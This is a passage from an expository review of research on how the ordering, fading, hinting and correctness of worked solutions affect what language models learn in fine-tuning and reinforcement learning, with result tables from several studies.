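A whole explanation can also come before or after the answer. In the answer-first layout of the shopping problem, the reasons come too late to help the model produce the 8, but they may still have helped it during training.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster. They gave a teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, each question with its correct answer and had it write a short rationale. They then fine-tuned three small students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, on the answer alone, on the rationale followed by the answer, or on the answer followed by the rationale. They also repeated the last two formats with the words of each rationale shuffled.

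The tests were CommonsenseQA, which has five choices per question; OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science and has four; and QuaRel, which covers comparisons between physical things and has two.

| Test and student | Answer only | Rationale before | Rationale after | Shuffled, before | Shuffled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 | 63.11% | 67.20% | 70.92% | 34.56% | 69.56% |
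| CommonsenseQA, Phi-1.5 | 67.77% | 70.83% | 72.56% | 19.37% | 72.19% |
| CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2B | 68.53% | 70.61% | 72.64% | 25.80% | 71.13% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-2 | 60.20% | 69.71% | 70.26% | 41.64% | 70.15% |
| OpenBookQA, Phi-1.5 | 56.81% | 63.49% | 72.49% | 38.81% | 69.51% |
| OpenBookQA, Gemma-2B | 58.15% | 65.85% | 68.93% | 35.17% | 67.28% |
| QuaRel, GPT-2 | 59.05% | 66.27% | 71.04% | 32.88% | 70.56% |
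| QuaRel, Phi-1.5 | 76.82% | 79.99% | 81.36% | 45.28% | 81.01% |
| QuaRel, Gemma-2B | 73.39% | 74.90% | 78.16% | 20.52% | 76.50% |

Rationales helped in every case, and they always helped more after the answer than before it. Some of the differences are tiny, such as GPT-2's half a point on OpenBookQA, which is about three questions in a test of 500. But all nine differences are in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance.

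Shuffling the words of the rationale lowered accuracy by at most three points when the rationale came after the answer, but lowered it severely when the rationale came first. With the shuffled rationale first, all three students scored below the 50% expected from guessing on QuaRel, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. A student trained this way has to write a jumble of words before its answer, and may never reach the answer.

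Wadhwa and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced words in the rationales with a mask marker. When most of the words were masked, student models trained with the rationale before the answer often wrote mask markers until they reached the length limit. At 60% masking, they did worse than students trained without rationales. When the rationale came after the answer, some of the benefit remained until more than 60% of the words were masked, and then scores leveled off at those of students trained on answers alone.

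The researchers also tested whether the benefit came only from extra computation by putting meaningless filler tokens before the answer in GPT-2's training data. Accuracy improved up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and eventually fell. It never matched the accuracy with real rationales, so the words contributed something even when they were out of order.

The students did about as well with only part of each rationale after the answer as with the full rationale. The rationales averaged 36 tokens, and Wadhwa and colleagues kept the 15 that most influenced the answer of a GPT-2 student trained on rationales. For the baseball question, these included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Words that people had picked as important, which the researchers tried only on QuaRel, helped less. Fifteen words that merely tend to occur in the same contexts as the answer gave almost no benefit. The useful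 words seem to be the ones that connect the question to the answer.

Such words can help with an answer that comes before them because a transformer predicts both using internal results that it computed while processing the question. If it predicts "strength" poorly, training adjusts the parameters that produced those results, for example so that the results for "bodybuilder" represent strength more clearly. This can improve the prediction of the answer too. On a new question, the model uses the adjusted parameters to write its answer first, so nobody needs to wait for the explanation. Zhao and colleagues' addition model, which couldn't learn its earlier digits without training on the last one, is a more extreme case of this effect.

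Wadhwa and colleagues found some support for this by reading off GPT-2's best guess at each layer. On questions that all the versions answered correctly, the version trained with rationales after the answer mostly gave the right choice a probability above 0.6 by layer 32. The version trained with rationales before the answer reached that point at layer 39, and the version trained without rationales reached it at layer 44.

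However, the comparison may be unfair to explaining first, because the teacher already had the right answer when it wrote its rationales. Its rationale for the baseball question begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds". A student that copies this opening states B before giving any reason, even when the rationale comes first. Writing the explanation then helps little, and the student may still explain badly. A rationale that worked towards its answer might have done better.

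Multi-step mathematics also differs because its calculations build on one another. The baseball question needs one or two associations, which a small model can make while it processes the question, but the shopping problem needs several calculations. An explanation after the 8 might teach the model to multiply more reliably, but on a new question it would still have to answer before writing down any intermediate results like the 12 and 42. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test mathematics. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that, with prompting and no training, reasoning after the answer was about as useful on word problems as no reasoning.

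### Conclusions ahead of their derivations

The closest evidence on harder problems comes from *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, which describes a method for companies that want to show users a model's reasoning without helping competitors train on it. The method removes remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait". It also has GPT-4o pick out a few intermediate conclusions in each passage and move them ahead of the reasoning that leads to them, while leaving the final answer in place.

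In the shopping problem, the rewritten solution might give the total cost of 42 dollars before the 12 dollars for pens and 30 for books. People have no trouble with this order. Mathematicians state a lemma before they prove it, and in a survey of 31 people, most judged the rewritten reasoning about as informative as the original. A model that has learned to write this way must produce the 42 before it has written the 12 or the 30. If the total is wrong, every later token depends on the wrong number.

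The study fine-tuned five student models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on original and rewritten solutions, and tested them on mathematics, programming and science. Rewriting the solutions lowered their average scores by 6 to 11 points. One student also trained on a larger dataset and lost 12 points. The 14-billion-parameter student's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 43.75% to 25.83%.

These results, along with earlier work in which shuffling the steps of long solutions harmed students, fit the view that derivations should come before conclusions when a problem takes many steps. But the study never tested the reordering without also removing the remarks. Removing them can leave a student with fewer examples of a model stopping to doubt itself, as when "But wait, let me verify this again to be sure" becomes a statement that verification is necessary. This alone could account for much of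 the damage, so a student trained on reordered solutions that kept the remarks might lose less than these figures suggest. The reordering was also mild, since GPT-4o was told to move only a few conclusions and leave everything else in place. Moving every conclusion forward might do more damage.

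## Removing steps as the learner improves

A teacher who starts novices on full solutions eventually has to withdraw the solutions, because an exam contains only problems. One way is fading, in which the teacher gradually removes worked steps and the learner fills them in. Researchers have tried related methods on language models, where removing the support also tests what the model has learned. If it has only learned to rely on written steps or hints, its improvement should disappear when they are removed.

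### Fading from either end

Solving a = ag + b for a takes three steps: subtracting, factoring and dividing. Backward fading removes these steps starting with the last, while forward fading starts with the first. Each row below represents a new equation of the same kind.

| Equation | Backward fading | Forward fading |
|---|---|---|
| First | The teacher shows all three steps | The teacher shows all three steps |
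| Second | The teacher subtracts and factors; the student divides | The student subtracts; the teacher factors and divides |
| Third | The teacher subtracts; the student factors and divides | The student subtracts and factors; the teacher divides |
| Fourth | The student does everything | The student does everything |

Either way, the student supplies six steps in total. The student also supplies six if two full worked examples alternate with two whole problems, the usual alternative to fading. So fading and alternation can have the same number of gaps in different places.

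In *From Example Study to Problem Solving* (2002), Renkl, Atkinson and colleagues compared fading with alternating examples and problems, first in ninth-grade physics lessons and then in two laboratory experiments. Students who studied faded examples did better on new problems with the same structure as those they had practised, but not reliably better on problems with a different structure. They also made fewer mistakes while practising, which seems to explain part of the benefit. Backward fading worked better than forward fading, perhaps because the student reads how a solution begins before having to continue it.

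Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill tried to extend the benefit to dissimilar problems in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems* (2003). They also prompted students to identify the principle behind each worked step. Fading with prompts produced medium to large effects (by convention, roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations) on both similar and dissimilar problems, and took no extra time. Self-explanation prompts usually produce weaker results than this, perhaps because naming a principle takes less effort than writing an open explanation.

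A fixed schedule removes a step whether or not the student is ready. Salden, Aleven and colleagues compared fixed with adaptive fading in a geometry tutor in *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (2010). The adaptive version stopped showing a step when the student's explanations suggested an understanding of the principle. Students who used it did best on delayed tests in both the laboratory and classrooms, but in classrooms they had no advantage on the immediate test.

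Adaptive fading makes sense because guidance can stop helping as a learner improves. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues taught trade apprentices to write programs for switching circuits. Worked examples helped more than problem solving at first, but after further training problem solving helped more, a pattern called expertise reversal. Cognitive load theory explains this as a redundancy effect, in which studying a solution the learner no longer needs wastes working memory.

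### Training answers that lose their steps

Two ways of training models resemble fading. In one, researchers delete the written steps from the training answers until the model answers without writing any. In the other, they put part of a solution in the question and later remove it, so the model has to write the missing steps itself, as a student would.

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained a model on full written steps, then deleted tokens from the start of the steps, eight more with each pass through the data. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360, which the training answers write with the digits reversed, as 84 + 063. The 8 is deleted first, then the 4, and so on until the model has to write the answer straight after the question.

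With this training, GPT-2 Small, which has only 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. The same model never succeeded when it trained on answers alone. There are far too many pairs of nine-digit numbers for it to have memorised the products. On GSM8K's word problems, the gains were smaller and less even.

| Model | Trained to write steps | Steps gradually deleted | Trained on answers alone |
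|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 35% | 17% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 51% | 38% |

These results help separate the two benefits of written steps, easier learning and extra computation. The models in the last two columns both answer without writing steps, so the 13-point difference between them for Mistral must come from training. Mistral loses the other 17 points by not writing steps when it answers. This split is rough because deleting the steps can go wrong. In two training runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in their random seed, one model learned the task and the other failed. Phi-3 kept almost none of the benefit of its written steps.

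Deleting steps from the end worked much worse than deleting them from the start, which is the reverse of the result for students. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can do the first steps while it processes the question, where it has many positions to compute at. The last steps depend on the earlier ones, so when the last steps are deleted, the model has to do them in the few positions left before the answer. This doesn't conflict with the result for students, because a student in backward fading can read the first steps and still writes the last ones herself.

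Later methods replace the written steps with hidden ones. Coconut (2024) feeds the model's internal state back in as its next input, and CODI (2025) trains a model that reasons this way to match one that writes its steps out. CODI did as well as training with written steps on GSM8K, but only for a model the size of GPT-2. SIM-CoT (2025) adds a training signal for each hidden step, because methods that supervise only the answer or the reasoning as a whole can be unstable.

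### Hints during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that earned a reward, here for a correct final answer, more likely. The common versions of this method compare the attempts at a problem with one another. If all of them fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from that problem. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance that G attempts include both a success and a failure is

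$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is about 8%. At a 50% success rate, that chance is over 99%. A hint that makes a very hard problem moderately hard can therefore make it useful for training.

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about finding solutions. Suppose a solution has two halves and the model gets each right once in 100 tries. It would need about 10,000 attempts to produce the whole solution, but only about 100 if the question included the first half.

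They started with 220,000 mathematics problems and kept the about 26,000 that a small model solved at most once in eight tries. They added the first half of a reference solution to each question as a hint, then dropped the problems that had become too easy. The student, Nemotron-1.5B, trained on these for 100 rounds. For the next 1,900 rounds, the hints contained only the first quarter of the solution. The five sets of competition problems used for testing contained no hints.

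| Training of Nemotron-1.5B | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 53.14% |
| 2,000 rounds without hints | 60.44% |
| 2,000 rounds with half the solution | 60.26% |
| 100 rounds with half, then 1,900 with a quarter | 63.26% |

Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself, which added 7.3 points without any hints. Hints added another 2.8 points, but only when they got shorter during training. Keeping half the solution in the question throughout was no better than giving no hints.

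A third stage without any hints brought no further improvement. This may be because the second stage, which showed the student a quarter of the solution, was already close to unaided practice. Before training, the student failed all eight attempts on 3,812 problems when it had no hint, on 3,155 when it saw a quarter of the solution, and on 143 when it saw half.

The start of a solution isn't always the part a student needs. Fang, Lin and colleagues illustrated this in *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (April 2026) with a problem about a farmer who keeps chickens, rabbits and geese. At night the chickens hide their heads and each goose stands on one foot, yet the difference between the number of visible feet and visible heads is the same as by day. There are 56 feet by day, and the task is to find how many heads are visible at night. The answer, 14, depends on noticing that there must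 be as many geese as chickens. The model they tested never solved the problem unaided. It succeeded in about 6% of attempts when shown the first three steps, which only set up the equations, and in 28% when shown only the step about geese and chickens.

The PieceHint method uses GPT-4 to divide each reference solution into pieces and rate the importance of each from 1 to 5. The hardest problems start with the three most important pieces as hints. PieceHint removes the least important remaining piece after every two times a problem appears in training, so even the hardest problems have no hints after six appearances.

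Nemotron-1.5B averaged 62.6% on six tests after this training, and 60.8% when the hints stayed throughout. QuestA's results also favor withdrawing hints, though its scores aren't comparable because the tests and settings differ. The difference here is small. Two parts of the study give different scores, 60.4% and 58.8%, for what seems to be the same alternative method, showing the first quarter of each solution. If repeated runs vary that much, the variation could account for most of the 1.8-point difference. Fang and colleagues report no score for this student after reinforcement learning without hints, but a larger student with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.8% without hints and 62.9% with PieceHint.

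### A teacher model that decides when to help

QuestA and PieceHint both withdraw hints on a fixed schedule. *AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a teacher model, GPT-5.5, to control the timing. The teacher reviews the student's attempts after every ten rounds of training, writes general advice for each type of task and sets how often the student sees it, up to half the time. In mathematics, it also sets how much of the reference solution to show with each problem. Before new advice is adopted, the student tries held-out tasks with the new advice, with the old advice and with none, and the teacher uses the results to decide what to keep.

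In the ten rounds before one mathematics review, the student had made eight attempts at each of 2,560 problems. It failed every attempt on 575 of them and succeeded every time on 156, so it could learn nothing from either group. For failed problems that showed at most a quarter of the solution, the teacher revealed another 20 percentage points. The teacher cut the hints by 10 points on problems the student always solved, and by 5 on other problems it solved more than half the time.

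With Nemotron-1.5B as the student, AutoScaffold averaged 62.4% on QuestA's five tests after 350 rounds. Zhang and colleagues compare this with QuestA's 61.1% after 1,100 rounds. QuestA reached 63.26% after 2,000 rounds, so AutoScaffold was faster but did not reach a higher score. AutoScaffold also added written advice to the hints, so it is hard to credit the result to the adaptive schedule alone.

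The teacher didn't withdraw much help overall. It showed the student an average of 28.7% of each solution at the start of training, 33.7% after 100 rounds and 26.7% at the end. But the student's success on 200 held-out problems without hints rose from 28.8% at round 80 to 38.3% at round 160, so it wasn't simply learning to rely on hints.

The case for limiting help is stronger in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. A student model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 93.9% of tasks after training with AutoScaffold and 86.7% after the same kind of reinforcement learning without advice. It completed 86.0% when it received advice in every training task, and 79.8% when the teacher model used its advice without testing it first. The student received no advice during any of these final tests.

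It is harder to tell which pieces of advice helped. At one review, the teacher found that the student was trying to heat food with the coffee machine or the stove, when only the microwave works. It rewrote the advice for heating tasks and for tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp. By the next review, success without advice had risen from 6.2% to 16.7% on heating tasks and from 19.6% to 34.7% on lamp tasks. But it had also risen from 21.6% to 47.4% on cleaning tasks, where the advice stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues conclude that part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Because the largest rise was on the tasks with unchanged advice, the before-and-after figures are weak evidence about the effect of the new advice.

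A better-controlled experiment made copies of the student at several points in training and trained each copy for 20 more rounds with the revised advice, the previous advice or no advice. The copy with the revised advice did best every time.

### Short solutions and a model that is already good

Reinforcement learning has a version of expertise reversal. Suppose a student model already solves a problem half the time, and a hint raises this to 99%. The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure falls from over 99% to about 8%, so the student learns less even though its success rate rises. The hint does harm by removing the failures that training compares with successes, whereas expertise reversal in people is usually attributed to wasted working memory.

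Supervised fine-tuning has no such mechanism, since the model learns from a finished answer whether or not it could have written one. Still, one result looks like expertise reversal. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already good at mathematics. They trained it on either short solutions from the public dataset NuminaMath-CoT or long chains of thought that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview generated for about 4,600 problems.

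| Test | Before fine-tuning | After short solutions | After long chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8% | 70.4% | 89.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6% | 36.4% | 58.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 40.0% |

The short solutions lowered the score on every test. The loss on AIME is only one problem out of 30, but on MATH-500 it is about 72 out of 500, far too many to be due to chance. The long chains also contain full solutions, with far more text, and they helped. This is evidence against the explanation that the model was past the stage at which worked examples help, because the longer solutions would then be expected to do at least as much harm.

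A more ordinary explanation is that the short solutions were poor training material. One of the study's sample short solutions counts the whole numbers n for which an expression with logarithms is a real number. It derives that n must be greater than 1,000, then that n must be at most 100. It drops the first condition and answers 100, but the correct answer is 901. Li, Cao and colleagues kept a long chain only if its final answer was correct, so if many of the short solutions were this bad, the model trained on them had worse examples to learn from.

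The model's makers had already trained it to write solutions in a certain style, and imitating the different style of the short solutions may also have disrupted patterns that worked. Other strong models have performed worse after fine-tuning too. In a comparison that Zhang and colleagues cite, supervised fine-tuning cut the average score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six mathematics tests from 65.8% to 41.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 68.7%.

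The model also wrote less after training on short solutions, averaging 515 tokens on MATH-500 problems instead of 684, which left it less room to work through each problem. After training on long chains, it averaged 3,972 tokens. The long chains include checking and changes of approach that the short solutions lack, so the two differ in content as well as length.

Training the model on its own short, correct solutions could separate these explanations. If its score did not fall, the original drop more likely came from the teacher or the style. To show expertise reversal, the same solutions would have to help a weaker model and harm a stronger one, but this experiment had only one student.

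### Success without the support

A student who solves the fourth equation in the fading table unaided no longer depends on the printed steps. The same reasoning applies to models. Deng and colleagues' models end up writing only the answer, so their scores can't depend on the look of a worked solution. The students in the hint experiments took their tests without hints, so their gains don't depend on having part of the solution in the question. These results are good evidence against the simplest form of dependence on a layout.

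Researchers could test headings in the same way, by removing them gradually. They would first train a model on answers that follow a template, then remove one heading at a time from the training answers. If the model kept its gain after the last heading was removed, it would no longer need the headings, although they might still have helped it learn.

But success after fading can be narrow. The multiplication models were trained and tested on nine-digit numbers, and the students in the 2002 fading experiments improved reliably only on problems similar to those they had practised. QuestA raised the average score of another small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, by 6.5 points on competition mathematics, but by 0.8 points on tests of science, logic and programming.

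## Training on answers whose content is wrong

Researchers can test what a model learns from training answers by making their content wrong while leaving their appearance mostly unchanged. If the model still improves almost as much as it does with the original answers, it probably didn't learn its mathematics from the numbers and conclusions in those answers. Wrong final answers reduce the improvement surprisingly little, but steps that don't follow from one another can eliminate most of it.

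### Wrong answers and random digits

Li, Cao and colleagues found that training on long solutions helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while training on short ones hurt it. They also trained the model on damaged versions of the long solutions. They started with 4,618 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct final answers. Each solution has a long passage of thoughts, including false starts and checks, followed by a tidy write-up.

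In one version, they used about the same number of solutions, but with wrong final answers. In others, they replaced digits with random ones, or removed remarks such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They also shuffled or deleted steps in the thoughts, or replaced them with steps from other solutions. The table gives the average score on MATH-500, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and the 2024 AIME, and the number of AIME problems solved.

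| Training answers | Average score | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.2% | 5 |
| Correct | 66.3% | 12 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% | 9 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | 9 |
| All digits random | 2.7% | 0 |
| All remarks such as "Wait" removed | 63.0% | 10 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 7 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | 4 |
| All steps replaced | 44.5% | 3 |

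(The study prints the average before training as 56.7%, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Training on wrong answers gave an average score 3.2 percentage points lower than training on correct ones. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 of those points, since each problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 in the average. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Removing half of the remarks gave an average of 65.9%, while removing only a fifth of them gave 62.3%, a gap of 3.6 points. So it isn't clear that the wrong answers did any harm.

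The way the loss works may explain why a student can cope with random digits, even though they look like much worse damage ("12 + 30 = 42" might become "72 + 35 = 41"). When 70% of digits are random, the other 30% are unchanged, and a random digit matches the original one time in ten, so the original digit appears 37% of the time and each of the other nine appears 7% of the time. The original digit is still by far the best prediction, so a student that minimises the loss should favour it, although the earlier digits in the solution are also unreliable, which makes the prediction harder. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student learns to write random numbers. This would explain why the score is 62.0% with 70% of the digits corrupted and almost zero with all of them corrupted. The experiment shows that the student tolerates a lot of noise, but it doesn't show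 that the numbers are unimportant.

A solution with a wrong final answer may also be mostly right. Someone could solve the shopping problem correctly up to the last line and then write 50 − 42 = 18. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that wrong solutions often contain correct steps that a student model can reuse, and that performance fell steadily as the researchers introduced more errors. In experiments with models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, training on model-written solutions often worked better than training on correct human ones, even when every model-written solution ended in a wrong answer. Paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like a model's improved the results. As in the experiment by Du and colleagues with edited human solutions, the wording seems to have mattered, so comparing wrong model-written solutions with correct human ones doesn't isolate the effect of correctness.

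### A larger comparison of right and wrong solutions

A fairer test uses the same teacher model for the correct and wrong solutions. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. This produced 22,222 solutions with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones, and they trained several Qwen and Llama models on each set. On five mathematics tests, training on the wrong solutions produced 94.7% of the gain that training on the correct ones did. The two sets also gave nearly the same results on tests of science, programming and general knowledge. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.7% before training, 32.2% after training on the correct solutions and 31.3% after training on the wrong ones.

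The students even got better at the problems for which they had seen only wrong answers. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of the training problems before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions and 36.4% after training on correct ones. The model clearly hadn't just memorised the wrong answers. Different attempts at a problem may go wrong in different places. The valid steps would then recur more often than any one mistake, much like the original digits among the random ones.

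Yu, Liang and colleagues conclude that long solutions mainly teach a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning. That is close to elicitation, though wrong solutions with many valid steps could also teach something new. The wrong solutions also come from harder problems on average, because problems the teacher always solved appear only among the correct solutions and problems it never solved appear only among the wrong ones. If harder problems make better training material, this difference could hide some of the damage from the errors.

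The same difficulty affects two results that seem to show wrong solutions helping:

- In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a student trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, while one trained on only the 421 correct ones scored 43.3%. That is a difference of two problems, and filtering had removed more than half of the examples and most of the longest ones.
- Yu, Liang and colleagues raised a small student's average from 20.4% to 26.4% by adding five wrong solutions for every correct one to a set of 512. The larger set had six times as many examples, so the fair comparison would be with the same number of additional correct solutions.

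Correct solutions can also be bad training material. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared solutions that one model wrote to the same problems with and without seeing the answer. Students learned much less from the solutions written with the answer visible, even though those solutions had the right final answers. The same happened with programming problems, where every solution passed its tests. Solutions written with the answer visible tend to state it near the start and then justify it, as the teacher's rationale did in the baseball question.

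A correct final answer is therefore a poor guide to whether a solution is worth training on. The survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues cites work that selected solutions by whether each step was relevant and followed from the one before. This gave better results than checking the final answer.

### Errors among many correct solutions

Toshniwal and colleagues tested how much error a training set can contain before it does noticeable harm. They made 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the solutions in a set bad. In some sets, the bad solutions were ones in which the 405-billion-parameter teacher had reached a wrong answer. In others, they were correct solutions attached to the wrong questions, such as a solution about darts attached to a question about pens and books.

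With at least 256,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter student lost little or nothing when up to 20% of the solutions were bad. It did well even when 40% were attached to the wrong questions, but a set of 256,000 would still contain about 154,000 correct pairs. The result therefore shows how well fine-tuning copes with errors, but gives little evidence about whether a student can learn from bad solutions alone.

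Training on a solution to a completely different problem does less harm than training on a wrong solution to the right one. The misplaced solution is still sound mathematics, and each step follows from the steps before it. Its relation to the question is random, so the student has no consistent mistake to learn. A strong teacher's wrong solution, however, may contain a plausible mistake that recurs on similar problems.

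Removing suspect solutions didn't help either. Toshniwal and colleagues used language models to find solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They tried four filters, which removed between 6% and 12% of a set of 128,000 solutions. The student model scored 43.6% when trained on the full set and between 43.0% and 43.8% when trained on the filtered sets. When they checked 20 of the rejected solutions by hand, only about 60% were wrong, so the filters also removed correct solutions.

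### Steps that don't follow from one another

In the experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues, changing most of the reasoning steps lowered scores much more than training on wrong answers did. A language model divided each solution's thoughts into steps, mostly at points where QwQ began checking its work or trying another approach. The researchers then shuffled, deleted or replaced a third, two thirds or all of the steps, and left the final write-up unchanged. Changing a third of the steps gave average scores between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as training on wrong answers. With two thirds changed, the average fell to 57.2% for shuffled steps, 53.5% for deleted steps and 52.0% for replaced steps.

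The paper's subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!" Li, Cao and colleagues use "structure" to mean the logical connection between steps, as when a check refers to a result that the solution has already reached, and "content" to mean details within a step, such as its digits. The subtitle is not a claim about layout, and they didn't test headings, numbering or any other purely visual feature.

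The replaced steps are good evidence against the importance of layout. Each one came from a correct solution and made sense by itself, but its content was wrong for the new problem, as a true step about counting combinations would be in a geometry problem. The altered solutions were about as long as the originals, had the same kinds of remarks, and ended with the same write-up. If students learned mainly from the look of a long solution, these should have worked nearly as well as the originals. Instead, the student scored almost ten points lower than before training.

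Shuffling keeps the right steps but breaks their logical order. A shuffled solution to the shopping problem might begin with 50 − 42 = 8, before the step that calculates 42. The student trained on shuffled solutions copied their style thoroughly. On AIME problems it wrote an average of 18,054 tokens and 210 remarks such as "Wait", compared with 13,088 tokens and 143 remarks after training on intact solutions. More than 92% of its responses began with a word like "Alternatively", even though no earlier approach had been given. This is probably because the researchers divided the solutions in a way that left many steps beginning with such a word, so one of them usually came first after shuffling.

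The student trained on shuffled steps wrote longer answers with more remarks, but kept only about two of the twelve points gained from intact solutions. It was clearly imitating the surface of the solutions, so their length and remarks weren't what made the originals useful. Replacing steps had a similar effect. The student trained on replaced steps referred to a "Case 2" without a "Case 1", and averaged between 5,100 and 5,400 tokens on every test regardless of difficulty, while the student trained on intact solutions wrote nearly four times as much on AIME as on MATH problems.

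Deleting all the steps leaves a short write-up by a strong teacher, with a correct answer. Training on these write-ups lowered the model's MATH-500 score from 84.8% to 79.2%, whereas training on the short solutions from NuminaMath-CoT had lowered it to 70.4%. Mistakes in the NuminaMath solutions may explain part of that earlier loss, but evidently not all of it, since short write-ups with correct answers also made the model worse.

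*Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) puts more emphasis on style. Lippmann and Yang identified patterns of wording and organisation in reasoning models' successful solutions, and used these patterns to train other models. The trained models did about as well even when some of the patterns led to incorrect answers. But a pattern such as returning to check a result is also a way of working on the problem, so copying it can improve how a model solves problems as well as its style.

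### Ten examples and the argument from format

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang and colleagues used far fewer examples and reached a more sceptical conclusion. They chose ten problems to match each test and had Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solve them. They then trained the base version of the same model on either these solutions or damaged ones, making twenty passes through the ten examples. The averages below cover five mathematics tests.

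| Ten training answers | Average | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.76% | 54.2% | 59.4% |
| Correct solutions | 64.04% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| Incorrect answers | 62.58% | 79.2% | 88.2% |
| Disrupted steps | 52.36% | 69.8% | 83.6% |
| Garbled characters | 51.62% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| Final answer doesn't match the reasoning | 46.74% | 48.4% | 67.6% |
| Answers alone | 8.3% | 16.8% | 2.6% |

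Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ten examples are too few to teach a model to reason.
2. Ten examples are enough to produce most of the gain from full training.
3. So most of the gain comes from imitating a format, and not from better reasoning.

The second premise has good support for this model. On a slightly larger group of six tests, the model averaged 34.5% before training and 57.3% after training on ten examples. The developers' fully trained version averaged 61.0%. Training on more examples, up to 2,500 from each source of problems, didn't improve the results. The first premise is also plausible, since ten solutions can't cover much mathematics.

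But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which show at most that the ten examples didn't teach the model most of the mathematics it used afterwards. The examples could still have elicited a skill the model already had. This is more likely than mere copying, since the trained model solved 135 more MATH-500 problems than the base model. To reach their conclusion, Yang and colleagues would have to rule this out, which requires knowing what the base model could already do.

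They mention the possibility of elicitation, in which fine-tuning activates existing abilities, but treat it as much the same as imitating a format. The results with incorrect answers fit elicitation well. Training on those answers kept 94% of the gain, as it might if its main effect was to get the model to work in steps.

The results for other base models also suggest elicitation, though less strongly. The same kind of training raised the six-test average of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 24.1% to 46.9%, but raised that of DeepSeek-Math-7B only from 9.9% to 10.2%. If copying a layout were enough to raise scores, the larger model should have improved too. However, DeepSeek-Math's score stayed the same on four of the six tests, so the ten training examples may have changed the model too little for it to learn even the layout.

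Training on answers alone taught the model to reply immediately, without the written steps it needs, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.4% to 2.6%. The drop therefore doesn't show that correct answers are useless. A better control would use badly laid-out solutions that still let the model write out its steps.

Disrupting the steps did less harm here than in the larger experiment, and more than half of the gain remained. Ten disordered examples may be enough to prompt a model to write steps, but too few to teach it to write them in the wrong order. A student model trained on thousands of examples can learn the disorder.

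Small differences in the table aren't reliable. When the researchers repeated the training with five other sets of ten correct solutions, GSM8K accuracy averaged 89.86% and varied by about half a point, yet the main table gives 84.2%. The base model's score on a test of college mathematics is 21.6% in that table and 37.5% elsewhere in the study. These discrepancies can't explain the overall gain of 26 points, but they make it unwise to rank garbled text against disrupted steps.

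### Reading shuffled steps

Models can make good use of shuffled steps when they only have to read them. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had three large models solve problems, then shuffled the lines of each solution and gave it back to the model that wrote it. The model then had to answer immediately after the words "Thus, the answer is".

On the 2025 AIME, shuffling the lines made almost no difference. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 78.0% either way, GPT-OSS-120B went from 91.3% to 90.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 88.7% to 89.7%. Without any written solution, their scores were between 0% and 4%, so the models were using the shuffled text. Shuffling lowered programming scores more, with OLMo falling from 55.9% to 46.3% and GPT-OSS from 50.3% to 43.4%. These figures contradict Chen and colleagues' statement that the loss was under half a point in all three fields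 they tested. The order of the lines matters more when the model has to produce a whole program than when it has to produce one number.

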